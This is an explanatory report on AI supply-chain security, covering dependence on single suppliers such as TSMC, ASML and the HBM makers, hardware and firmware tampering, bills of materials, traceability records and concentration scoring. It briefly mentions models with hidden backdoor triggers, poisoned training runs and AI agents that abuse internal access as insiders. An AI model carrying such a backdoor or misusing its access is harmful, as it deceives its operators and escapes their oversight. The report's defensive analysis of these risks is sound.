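# Supply-chain security for AI hardware and software: dependence on single suppliers and the risk of tampering

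## What is the AI supply chain, and how can it fail?

The AI supply chain is the network of firms, materials, machines, software and data behind a working AI system. A chatbot runs on thousands of specialized chips in a data center. Those chips need memory, circuit boards, cables, cooling, power equipment and software, much of which outside companies and volunteers wrote. Supply-chain security means keeping these parts available and making sure that nobody has secretly altered them on the way.

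Governments and researchers have not agreed on where the chain begins and ends. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Brackett (2026) includes every physical and virtual resource that developers need to build and deploy AI models, from raw materials to manufacturing capacity. She warns that a definition that is too broad makes it hard to set priorities, and one that is too narrow misses risks. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Plexal, a British innovation company, and GCSCC, an Oxford University cyber security center, divide the chain into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, the "AI core" of data, algorithms and models, deployment, and the interfaces that people use.

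Buyers sort their suppliers into tiers by distance from the final buyer. Tier 1 suppliers sell to the buyer, tier 2 suppliers sell to tier 1, and so on. Buyers often know little about the more distant tiers. Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organizations, and 78 percent reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The sample is tiny, but the respondents were interested enough in the subject to attend a workshop on it.

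### One server, from design to use

The most valuable part of an AI server is the accelerator, a chip that performs many of an AI model's calculations at once. Companies such as NVIDIA design accelerators, and NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) states that the company relies on outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), engineers define the logic of the circuit, designing each block themselves or licensing a ready-made one, called an IP core, from a vendor. Specialized software then translates the logic into a physical layout that suits one factory's process. For a leading AI chip this takes a year or longer.

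A software or IP vendor could stall a chip project by refusing a license. A vendor or a dishonest engineer could also add a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that usually lies dormant until a trigger occurs. The chip-technology company Rambus reports that in August 2026 the US National Security Agency released a catalog of intentional threats to custom chips during design and manufacturing.

The design files go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. NVIDIA uses foundries such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung. The foundry shines ultraviolet light through photomasks, which work like stencils, onto a silicon wafer, etches the pattern, and builds up the circuit layer by layer over hundreds of steps. The foundry could withhold capacity, and its suppliers of wafers, gases, chemicals and machines could halt its production. A secret change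 to a photomask would appear on every chip made with it.

Another plant usually cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and packages them. AI accelerators use advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into one unit on a shared base. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips that feed data to the processor quickly. NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. If the memory maker or the packaging plant stops deliveries, finished processors sit in storage. A packaging plant also handles bare chips, so a worker there could swap one. The plant runs final tests, some at extreme temperatures and voltages, but these detect malfunctions, so a chip with a dormant Trojan would probably pass.

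Contract manufacturers then build the server. NVIDIA names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its final products. Workers mount the accelerators alongside ordinary processors, network adapters, storage controllers and power supplies. A shortage of one cheap component can delay an expensive machine. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the physical parts in a product, with their makers and origins. An assembler could fit a component that the list omits, or load altered firmware, which is software stored in a device and run below the operating system.

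The baseboard management controller (BMC) is an attractive place for such a change. It is a small computer on a server's main board that operators use to control the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that a BMC works independently of the server's operating system and can install firmware updates and control how the server starts. Malicious firmware can survive even if an operator reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk.

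Freight companies, warehouses, distributors and customs officers handle the server next. A government can stop it at the border or set conditions for its release. NVIDIA reports, for instance, that a February 2026 US license to sell its H200 chips to certain Chinese customers requires the chips to be inspected in the United States before they are shipped onward. Spies may also secretly intercept a shipment to inspect or alter it, then send it on its way, a practice called interdiction. Buyers guard against this with a chain of custody, a record of who held an item at each moment between factory and installation. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that attackers could also alter cables, cooling or power systems before installation, wherever the maker is based.

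At the data center, the operator's staff and contractors put the servers into racks and wire them together. Many of the longer links use glass fiber, with a plug-in module called an optical transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. The building also needs transformers, generators and other electrical equipment. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* describes weak supply of that equipment as something that can hold back AI data centers. Late deliveries can leave finished servers without power. The installers also have physical access to the machines, which few remote attackers get.

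Firmware is the first software to run on the server. A well-designed machine checks it against a root of trust, a protected component whose keys and code every later check on the device depends on. The machine can then produce an attestation, a signed report of its identity and the firmware it runs. If someone has altered the root of trust, the signature is very weak evidence that the report is accurate.

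Operators next load drivers and libraries of ready-made code. Some belong to one company, such as CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its chips. Others, such as PyTorch, a popular library for building and training models, are open-source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code. Brackett writes that nearly every AI system depends on third-party open-source software. Finally, operators load the model, which they may have trained themselves or downloaded from a public site such as Hugging Face. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 commentary from the British defense think tank, reports over 2.5 million public models there.

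A software company could end a license or stop issuing security updates, and a public site could take a package down. Tampering with software doesn't require access to a factory, because whoever controls a popular package can add malicious code to its next release. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (New Zealand's NCSC, 2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, describes model files that run hidden code as soon as a user opens them. It also describes models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. The agencies advise buyers to ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the software components in a program with their versions and suppliers, and an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), which extends that list to models, datasets and how developers made them.

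### Supply cut-off and tampering

Nearly every firm on the server's route could withhold or alter something, and these are separate failures. In a supply cut-off, a supplier, government, disaster or war stops the delivery of a part. Tampering is a deliberate, hidden change to hardware or software before it reaches its user.

TSMC is the clearest case of the risk of a cut-off. A buyer may trust the company completely, and TSMC has every commercial reason to deliver chips that haven't been tampered with, but a large earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan would still stop deliveries. Such a buyer has a single-source dependency, meaning it relies on one firm, plant or country for something it cannot replace quickly. RUSI says the problem with advanced chips is the lack of alternative suppliers, and has little to do with whether the existing one deserves trust. Buyers can also face a cut-off because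 of a dispute that doesn't involve them, as carmakers did in late 2025, when China put export controls on chips from the manufacturer Nexperia during a dispute with the Dutch government.

Tampering can happen even when a part has many suppliers. Suppose ten companies make an interchangeable power cable. If one closes, the buyer can order from another with little delay. An attacker, however, needs to alter only one company's batch, or the stock in a warehouse that carries all ten brands. RUSI compares a compromised software package to a trusted warehouse of standard bolts where someone has replaced good bolts with defective ones, so that every product built with them inherits the flaw. Having ten suppliers may even give the attacker ten factories to try, though it also limits how many of the buyer's machines one bad batch can reach.

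Buyers notice a supply cut-off when a delivery does not come, but tampering may stay hidden for years. Ordinary faults make tampering harder to spot. Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips pass factory tests and then silently produce wrong results. An operator who finds a wrong result cannot tell at once whether the chip is defective or sabotaged.

A remedy for supply disruptions may therefore do nothing against tampering, and vice versa. NVIDIA guards against shortages by placing non-cancellable orders earlier than it used to and by paying premiums and deposits to secure capacity, but these measures would not reveal a Trojan. Inspection and attestation do not help a buyer whose only supplier has shut down.

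An adversary-sourced part, made or controlled by a firm subject to a government that the buyer's government treats as hostile, carries both risks. The firm's government could order it to stop deliveries or to alter what it delivers. IAPS raises both concerns about Chinese components in AI data centers. One official response is the Covered List, the US communications regulator's list of equipment that cannot receive new authorization for the US market. However, banning a suspect supplier may leave buyers dependent on the few that remain.

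### Who might attack, and what they would want

Analysts worry most about attacks by states. IAPS names China and Russia, and notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed inside critical US networks for months or years without detection. This is strong evidence that these groups are skilled at breaking into networks, but weaker evidence that they can alter chips or servers in a factory, which takes different people and access. States do have one advantage over other attackers at the factory stage, because they can give orders to companies on their own soil.

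Criminals mostly want money and tend to attack software, where an attack costs little and reaches many victims. In a 2024 case cited in the joint guidance, users who installed a compromised AI library also installed a program that mined cryptocurrency. The gap in capability between criminals and states may be narrowing. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly powerful.

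Insiders are employees, contractors and administrators who abuse access they already have. An insider could work at any firm along the chain, and a state or criminal group could recruit one. Guo and Tomlinson add AI agents to the category because these programs act on their own and operators increasingly give them access to internal systems.

Many attackers want a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that largely determine what it can do. IAPS puts the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars, yet a thief could easily use a stolen copy. The files run to terabytes, so they are hard to transfer out unnoticed, but a backdoor in a server or network part would help an attacker do it. GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain* describes the worry that organizations will buy equipment that already contains a backdoor for a later attack.

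Other attackers would want sabotage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists sabotaging or poisoning a training run among the most serious threats, and a cruder attacker could try to break the machinery. A supplier state can also seek leverage, the power to win concessions by threatening to withhold parts, and may gain it without ever stopping a shipment.

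Sabotage and control over replacement parts could reinforce each other. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report's claim that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. China could then delay the replacement parts. The report redacts the details of the attack, so outsiders cannot check those figures, but such a delay is plausible wherever the attacker's country also makes the parts.

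### Why the speed of building matters

Companies are buying AI hardware so quickly that there is little time for checks. NVIDIA took in $89.0 billion from data center products in the quarter that ended in July 2026, 117 percent more than a year earlier. In Guo and Tomlinson's judgement, this demand has compressed innovation cycles and created a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". Their draft leaves supply chains to a separate effort and gives no data for this claim, so it is only expert opinion from a standards agency.

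The reasoning behind it is sound, though. A buyer who has waited months for scarce parts has little power to demand an audit and is strongly tempted to accept whatever arrives. Outside researchers have trouble checking the hardware themselves because, as IAPS notes, its designs are proprietary. IAPS also expects private firms to spend too little on security, since a breach would harm national security and other companies as well as the firm that suffered it. Operators can build protections into a new data center more simply and cheaply than they can add them later, and some protections have to be there from the start.

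## How can anyone find out where the parts come from?

A company that buys an AI server gets an invoice from its tier 1 supplier but often no record of who made the parts inside. To find out, it can question the supplier, search public records, take a machine apart or ask for a parts list. Each method has gaps, so a thorough investigation uses several.

### Questionnaires

The cheapest method is for a buyer to send its supplier a questionnaire asking where it manufactures, whom it buys from and how it guards against counterfeit parts. The supplier puts similar questions to its own suppliers and passes the answers back up the chain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends such questionnaires alongside parts lists in *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), written by a working group of officials and companies.

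Suppliers' answers get less reliable further down the supply chain. A tier 1 supplier has a contract to protect, but a laser maker at tier 3 may never have heard of the buyer and has little reason to reply. A supplier may also lie or not know the answer. Even true answers go out of date. CISA notes that a supplier's statement that it complies with the rules on restricted companies is valid only at one point in time, because governments keep amending the lists.

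### Trade and ownership records

Customs records are available without the supplier's cooperation. Importers declare what a shipment contains, its value and its country of origin, and governments publish totals for each category of goods. The Coalition for Prosperous America uses such figures in *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* to argue that the United States imports more than 95 percent of its servers and that Taiwan alone supplies $86 billion of data-processing equipment. The group campaigns for tariffs, so it has an interest in making dependence on imports look alarming.

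Trade figures show where finished machines come from, so a server assembled in Mexico counts as a Mexican product regardless of who made its memory, circuit boards and power supplies. The categories are also broad and group AI servers with other computers. Shipping manifests give more detail about individual deliveries, but US importers can ask customs to keep their names out of the published versions.

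A government's own purchasing records can be just as incomplete. Over 200,000 suppliers contribute to the US Defense Department's purchases, according to *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The main federal procurement database shows little about where these suppliers make their goods, or whether the firms that supply materials and parts are foreign.

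Company registers, stock market filings and commercial databases help identify who controls a supplier. For example, US law bars the government from buying certain equipment from the Chinese radio maker Hytera and its subsidiaries and affiliates. CISA points out that the ban therefore covers telecom equipment sold under the PowerTrunk brand, which a search for "Hytera" would miss.

Inconsistent company names make parts hard to trace even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, the packaging company ASE also appears in records as ASE Technology Holding Co and Advanced Semiconductor Engineering. Company identification numbers would solve this, but the existing systems leave out many small and foreign component makers. After a merger, one part may carry two numbers, one from each company.

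A company's headquarters and its production can also be in different countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and records headquarters and production locations separately. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but production on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one position, while production on Vietnamese territory accounts for four. An analyst who used only one of these measures would miss most of either Switzerland's or Vietnam's role. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link proves that a government controls the activity.

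### Taking a machine apart

In a teardown, engineers open a server, photograph the boards, read the markings on each chip and compare what they find with the supplier's claims. They can X-ray a sealed package or dissolve it to look at the chip inside. This is the only method here that starts with the hardware itself, so it can reveal parts missing from the paperwork.

However, inspecting a machine identifies only the parts in that machine. A manufacturer may switch to another supplier's capacitor halfway through a production run, so later servers will differ from the one inspected. A chip's marking may also be false. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards agency, lists re-marking, in which someone prints a new label on an old or inferior chip, among the threats. Even a genuine marking identifies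 the chip's brand, but not necessarily the factory that packaged it or the company that supplied the wafer.

Inspectors who suspect tampering can also compare a part, physically and electrically, with a "golden reference", a sample they trust. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, says such checks take too much time and money for broad use. The association was arguing against new duties on its members, but its point is hard to dispute for a data center with tens of thousands of accelerators, where operators can realistically inspect only some of them.

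### The hardware bill of materials

A buyer could use a hardware bill of materials (HBOM) to see which parts should be in the machine. CISA's HBOM framework gives vendors a common format with seven categories of data fields.

| Category | Examples of what the vendor enters |
|---|---|
| Header | The list's author and date; the product's name, number and supplier |
| Entity name | Main and alternate manufacturers; component makers |
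| Entity location | Headquarters, factories, and sites that package and test chips |
| Finished product details | Hardware and firmware versions |
| Component information | Part numbers, type and description |
| Component details | Component version and technical specifications |
| Production details | Share bought from each supplier, delivery time in days, quantity per unit |

The format lists the company that sells a chip separately from the factory that makes it. In one of CISA's examples, the made-up company ACMECOM supplies a chip, a separate foundry makes it at its Fab 10 plant, and XYZ Inc. packages and tests it. A list with a single "country of origin" column would leave out most of this information.

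Complex products need nested lists of parts. A server's HBOM might have one line for an accelerator board, which then needs its own HBOM listing its chips, connectors and voltage regulators. CISA gives the example of a product that needs four linked lists. If the accelerator board's maker refuses to supply the board's HBOM, the buyer can't identify the board's parts from the server's HBOM.

Buyers want different things from an HBOM, and the framework divides these uses into three groups with eight subtypes:

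- Compliance covers government rules, the requirements of an industry or customer, and a company's internal and quality standards.
- Security covers untrusted companies and places, and untrusted, compromised or counterfeit parts.
- Availability covers the effects of world events, single points of failure, and chances to make purchasing more efficient.

Each use needs different fields. If a lockdown closes factories in Shenzhen, as happened under China's zero-Covid policy, the buyer searches the location fields for Shenzhen to find the affected products, then uses the production details to judge how badly the closure will affect it. To check for a company named in a ban, the buyer starts with the name and location fields. When a government adds a company to its list, the buyer can search the HBOMs it already has instead of sending out a new questionnaire.

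CISA's framework for hardware bills of materials (HBOMs) has fields for a firmware version and supplier, but no method for examining where the firmware came from. An HBOM describes the product at the time of sale, so a later repair or redesign makes it wrong. CISA left to future work how a buyer would verify an HBOM and what right a customer has to demand one. Until there is a way to verify an HBOM, its accuracy depends on the vendor's knowledge and honesty. A hardware Trojan inside a genuine chip would not appear on an HBOM.

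### Linking records from factory to data center

A parts list describes a product at one point in time. NIST has worked on a common structure for recording what happens to parts along the supply chain, which different industries can adapt. The second public draft of its report IR 8536, *Supply Chain Traceability* (2025) by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, describes records for five kinds of event: make, assemble, ship, receive and employ.

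For an AI server, the chipmaker could give a chip a lasting identifier and write a "make" record, then a "ship" record when the chip leaves. The board maker would write "receive" and "assemble" records that link back to the chipmaker's. The server maker would do the same, and the data center operator would write an "employ" record when installing the machine. An authorized buyer could then trace the records back from the rack to the chip factory.

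The links carry cryptographic checks, commonly a hash, which is a short code computed from everything in a record. If someone later edits the record, the code no longer matches, and anyone following the link can tell. The companies can keep their records in separate repositories, with rules about who may read what.

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed a record since its author wrote it, but not that the author told the truth. Pease and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the integrity of each contributor. The records also won't reveal a swapped chip if the thief copies the original's identifier onto the substitute. The Semiconductor Industry Association is right that tracing chips cannot by itself reliably detect tampering, especially by skilled and well-funded attackers. But it can narrow the search by showing which machines contain parts from a suspect factory or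 shipment.

### How far companies use these systems in 2026

Both systems are at an early stage. Use of the HBOM framework is voluntary, and the Semiconductor Industry Association describes only one attempt to require HBOMs. The Department of Commerce proposed the requirement for its rule on internet-connected vehicles, then dropped it after industry objected. Companies instead file a declaration of conformity, which resembles the kind of statement that CISA considered useful only for one point in time. Work on software lists has moved faster, and CISA and partner agencies have issued updated minimum elements for an SBOM.

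NIST published the final version of IR 8536, its meta-framework for tracing manufacturing supply chains, in September 2026. NIST said in its announcement, *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, that the accompanying sample software was still in final review. The software is intended for experiments in a controlled laboratory, according to the project page for *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*.

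A separate NIST effort focuses on chips. In January 2026 the agency brought together Google, Microsoft, IBM, chipmakers, car companies and officials. Lightman and colleagues report that the participants agreed that no single company could solve the problem, but that few wanted to replace their internal tracking systems with a universal one. A group of officials and chip companies listed further development and deployment of HBOMs among its goals for 2028–2029. According to the notes beside that goal, the government must prove it is willing to enforce adoption or provide incentives for it. As of May, NIST had not begun building its prototype and expected to hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

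An operator equipping a data center today cannot count on receiving a full hardware bill of materials (HBOM) for each server, let alone a linked history of every chip. A very large customer may be able to get an HBOM by requiring it in the contract.

### Scoring a dependency

Once a buyer knows its suppliers, it can estimate how badly a supply cut-off would hurt. The simplest measure is the largest supplier's share. A better one is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The analyst squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the squares:

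Index = (share 1)² + (share 2)² + (share 3)² + ...

A single supplier has a 100% share, which gives 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Ten suppliers with 10% each give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones.

In an invented example, a buyer gets 50 percent of its LX-40 optical transceivers from vendor A, 30 percent from vendor B and 20 percent from vendor C. The concentration index, which sums the squared percentages, is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. That looks tolerable, since it is about what a buyer would get from two or three equal suppliers.

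Now suppose that all three vendors buy the laser inside the module from one maker. The index at tier 2 is then 10,000, and the buyer has a single-source dependency that it can't see in its own purchase orders. The first figure also understates the buyer's exposure if B and C have the same parent company, or if A and B assemble their modules in the same country.

| How the analyst groups the invented suppliers | Shares (percent) | Index |
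|---|---|---|
| By module vendor | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 |
| By owner, if B and C share a parent | 50, 50 | 5,000 |
| By country, if A and B assemble in one | 80, 20 | 6,800 |
| By laser maker | 100 | 10,000 |

If some suppliers don't answer, the score can only be given as a range. Suppose A and B confirm that they use the same laser maker and C refuses to reply. The tier 2 index could be as low as about 6,400 if C spreads its purchases over many other makers, or as high as 10,000 if C uses the same maker as A and B.

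The damage depends on how long it takes to qualify a substitute as well as on concentration. A buyer that gets all its screws from one shop scores 10,000 for concentration but can switch within a day. Qualifying a substitute means finding another maker, testing its part in the finished product, signing a contract and receiving usable deliveries. The last figure the analyst needs is stock in hand, measured in months of normal use.

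If the LX-40's laser maker shut down, the buyer would need twelve months to qualify a substitute laser, but its stock of modules would run out after three, leaving a gap of nine months. If only vendor A shut down, the buyer would lose half its supply, so the same stock would last six months, and vendors B and C might expand in that time. The laser maker, which the buyer has never dealt with, is therefore a greater danger than the vendor with the largest share.

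Even nine months may be too optimistic, because the laser maker's other customers would all be looking for a substitute at the same time, and the first to sign would take the spare capacity. But the module vendors may have their own stock of lasers, and two months' worth would cut the gap to seven months. A buyer can shorten the gap much further by qualifying a second laser before anything goes wrong.

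An HBOM provides some of the information needed for this calculation. CISA's framework has fields for each supplier's share, the alternate manufacturer and the delivery time. Delivery time is how long an existing supplier takes to fill an order, which may be a few weeks even for a part that takes a year to replace. The framework has no field for qualification time or stock, so the buyer has to work those out. None of these figures measures the risk of tampering.

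### Why suppliers resist, and the replies

Chip companies treat their lists of suppliers as trade secrets. The Semiconductor Industry Association, commenting on the draft of IR 8536, notes that a chip company's customers may also be its competitors. If a customer learned which outside firm helped design a chip, it could hire away the engineers and build a replacement. That worry is realistic in AI because several large cloud companies buy accelerators and also design their own.

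Cost is another objection. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that a chip factory may use 300 different inputs and that a chip can cross up to seven borders during production. Someone would have to collect and protect records of all this. Participants at the January workshop reached no clear consensus on who should pay, though Lightman and colleagues expect consumers to absorb the cost in the end.

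A complete map would also help an attacker, who could use it to find the one laser maker that everybody depends on. Ivezic (2026) similarly argues in *Your CBOM Is a Target List With a Long Half-Life* that an inventory of an organization's encryption ranks the weakest points and stays useful to attackers for years. A hardware map would probably stay useful for a long time too, because companies keep servers for years and seldom change factories. The danger grows when one database holds the lists of many companies.

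NIST proposes selective disclosure in response. Under the final IR 8536, *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, companies share only the data that a buyer needs, and the system needs no central repository. The chip industry's proposals are similar. The Semiconductor Industry Association wants a voluntary system that stores links to each owner's data rather than the data itself, with limits on who may search, how often and for what. It singles out bulk searches as a risk because someone could use them to reconstruct a company's sales, suppliers and customers.

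These limits answer much of the secrecy objection, but they can also keep buyers from discovering a shared supplier. The buyer of the LX-40 found its hidden dependency by comparing three vendors' suppliers, which it could not have done if each vendor had withheld the laser maker's name. One solution is to let a trusted third party see the names and report only that all three are the same.

The risk that attackers could use a map of the supply chain is a good reason to guard the map closely, but a weak reason not to make it. A government that might cut off supplies can already ask its own companies what they make and who buys it, so secrecy against that government mostly leaves the buyer uninformed. Secrecy gives better protection against criminals and against states with no factories in the chain.

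At the January workshop, the companies in the hyperscaler group, which represented the largest data center operators, proposed to estimate the added cost during a trial. Their figures would be useful because neither side has yet estimated the cost of tracing an AI server.

### What governments have mapped

The US Department of Commerce has built a tool called SCALE to assess supply chain risk. The department's 2024 *Fact Sheet* describes a set of indicators that compare risks across industries and show what drives them. An industry-level tool could flag transformer manufacturing as risky, but it would not identify the factory that made a particular data center's transformer. The department also planned a meeting in autumn 2024 for suppliers and customers to discuss bottlenecks and risky dependencies in AI data centers. A bill in Congress, the *Promoting Resilient Supply Chains Act of 2025*,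 proposed a program in the department to make critical supply chains more resilient and respond to crises.

The Defense Department has several projects to learn more about its own supply chains. GAO recommended that it set resources, priorities and deadlines for combining and sharing the data, which suggests that the projects' data has not yet been fully combined or shared.

Academic researchers have mapped the supply chain more broadly. Liu and Turobov compared their 137 supply-chain elements with 117 policy documents from most of 47 countries and territories, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026) reports the Cambridge finding that up to a third of the chain is "invisible" to governments. The comparison relied on policy documents, so officials may know about some of these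 parts without having written them into a strategy. Liu and Turobov found that policies concentrate on familiar end products, such as large language models, and leave out the materials, design, packaging and networking hardware behind them.

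## Which steps in making AI chips rest on one supplier or one country?

The hardest companies to replace in AI chipmaking are based in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Many have similarly large market shares, but losing some would do harm much sooner than losing others. A chip designer that loses its foundry soon runs out of chips to sell, while a factory that cannot buy new lithography machines can keep using the ones it has.

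### Design software and lithography machines

Engineers lay out chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Most of it comes from three suppliers: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned. Rivals struggle because a foundry writes detailed rules for each of its manufacturing processes and checks particular programs against them. A designer that switched programs would have to redo much of its work.

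In late May 2025 the US government told the three companies that they needed licenses to sell to China, then dropped the requirement about five weeks later. Chinese designers could keep using the software they had already installed, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would cope with a long ban.

Factories print the finest parts of a chip design onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, creating a hot gas that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. That is about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in the next best machines, which allows much finer lines. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and ASML has no ready substitute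 for them.

ASML and its partners took about two decades to turn EUV lithography from an idea into a machine that factories could rely on. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led the field, sell lithography machines, but none that use EUV. China reportedly had an EUV prototype by 2025, but it would still have to be developed into a machine that prints thousands of wafers a day with very few faults. A buyer that lost access to ASML's machines would probably have to wait about a decade for an equivalent.

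If ASML stopped deliveries, new factories would suffer first, because existing machines would run for as long as their owners could get spare parts and servicing. TSMC does not expect a shortage of machines. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, finance chief Wendell Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion plans. An analyst on the call said ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028.

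### Leading-edge fabrication

TSMC earned about 70 percent of all contract chipmakers' revenue in mid-2025. That figure includes older kinds of chip, so it understates the company's position in AI, where designers want the newest processes. Those processes, called 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer, brought in 41 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news article *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). In the same article, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that almost every AI company works with TSMC.

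Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, and both have more money than before, Samsung from its memory business and Intel from the US government. Wei told investors in July that money is less important than technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust. He said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the factories and reach high output. A customer that changes foundry has to learn the new process, make test chips and wait for capacity, which he estimated takes about five years.

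Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but their behavior supports him. TSMC's 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer capacity was still short in September, with NVIDIA and Apple taking the largest allocations, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TSMC plans to wait until 2030 to adopt High-NA EUV, ASML's newest type of machine. Some competitors are moving earlier, but new machines alone have not closed the gap.

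Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, which lies in an earthquake zone and which China claims as its territory. In April 2024 the island's strongest earthquake in 25 years stopped production, but TSMC had most of its machines running again within days. This suggests that TSMC could recover quickly from another quake of that size at that distance from its factories, but it has little bearing on a blockade, which could last for months and stop the imported fuel that generates most of Taiwan's electricity.

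Buyers would have few spare chips to fall back on. Wei said in July that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips do not end up in storage. Accelerators already in data centers would keep working, but deliveries of new ones would mostly stop.

Building replacement factories would take years even with unlimited money. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the average time from permit application to first production at over three years in the United States, about a year and a half longer than in Taiwan. CSIS also estimates that 44.2 percent of US imports of logic chips, the kind that process data, come from Taiwan, but warns that this may understate Taiwan's share of data center chips.

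### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. They grind DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, until they are thinner than a hair, then stack them and connect the layers through thousands of tiny vertical channels. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimates of the three companies' HBM revenue for the first half of the year. The Korean news report *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) gives figures from the research firm TrendForce for all types of DRAM.

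| Company | Share of HBM revenue, Q1 2026 | Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | Share of all DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20.6% |

The second-quarter HBM shares add to 101 percent, presumably because of rounding. Their Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, is about 3,900 by company and about 7,200 by country of headquarters. The country figure is higher because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean.

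In 2026, SK Hynix, the leading HBM supplier, had trouble aligning the data signals in HBM4, the newest generation, and customers took longer to approve it. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports TrendForce's analysis that this delayed full production until the third quarter. Samsung had been shipping HBM4 since February. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred those figures from regional export statistics, so they are rough, but they suggest that one established maker can replace part of another's output within a few months; a company with no approved product would need years.

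Memory was in short supply throughout the year. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 24.5 percent in one quarter, to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Hsiao (2026) reported in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter and long-term agreements with 14 major customers. TrendForce expected average DRAM prices, including HBM, to rise another 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter.

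AI chip output kept growing despite the shortage. NVIDIA's data center revenue more than doubled in the year to July, and higher prices alone are unlikely to explain that. Because of the shortage, buyers would have paid for more accelerators than companies could build, but the shortfall is hard to estimate. Makers of phones and PCs bore much of the burden. The three big memory companies had moved production toward advanced products, and older kinds of DRAM ran short. Revenue at Nanya, a Taiwanese company that makes those older kinds, rose by 60 percent in one quarter.

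### Advanced packaging and substrates

TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It joins the processor and HBM on a shared base, then mounts that assembly on a larger board called a package substrate. Wei told investors in July that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". This is direct evidence that packaging is limiting the supply of AI chips, because it comes from the company that does the work. He welcomed competition from EMIB-T, Intel's rival method, since chips that Intel packages may still use TSMC wafers.

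Competitors have to match TSMC's quality as well as its volume, because a failed package can waste an expensive processor and all the memory around it. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's success rate is above 98 percent. Competitors also have to match the size of TSMC's packages. By October TSMC was mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and Wei believed that no other company could do this.

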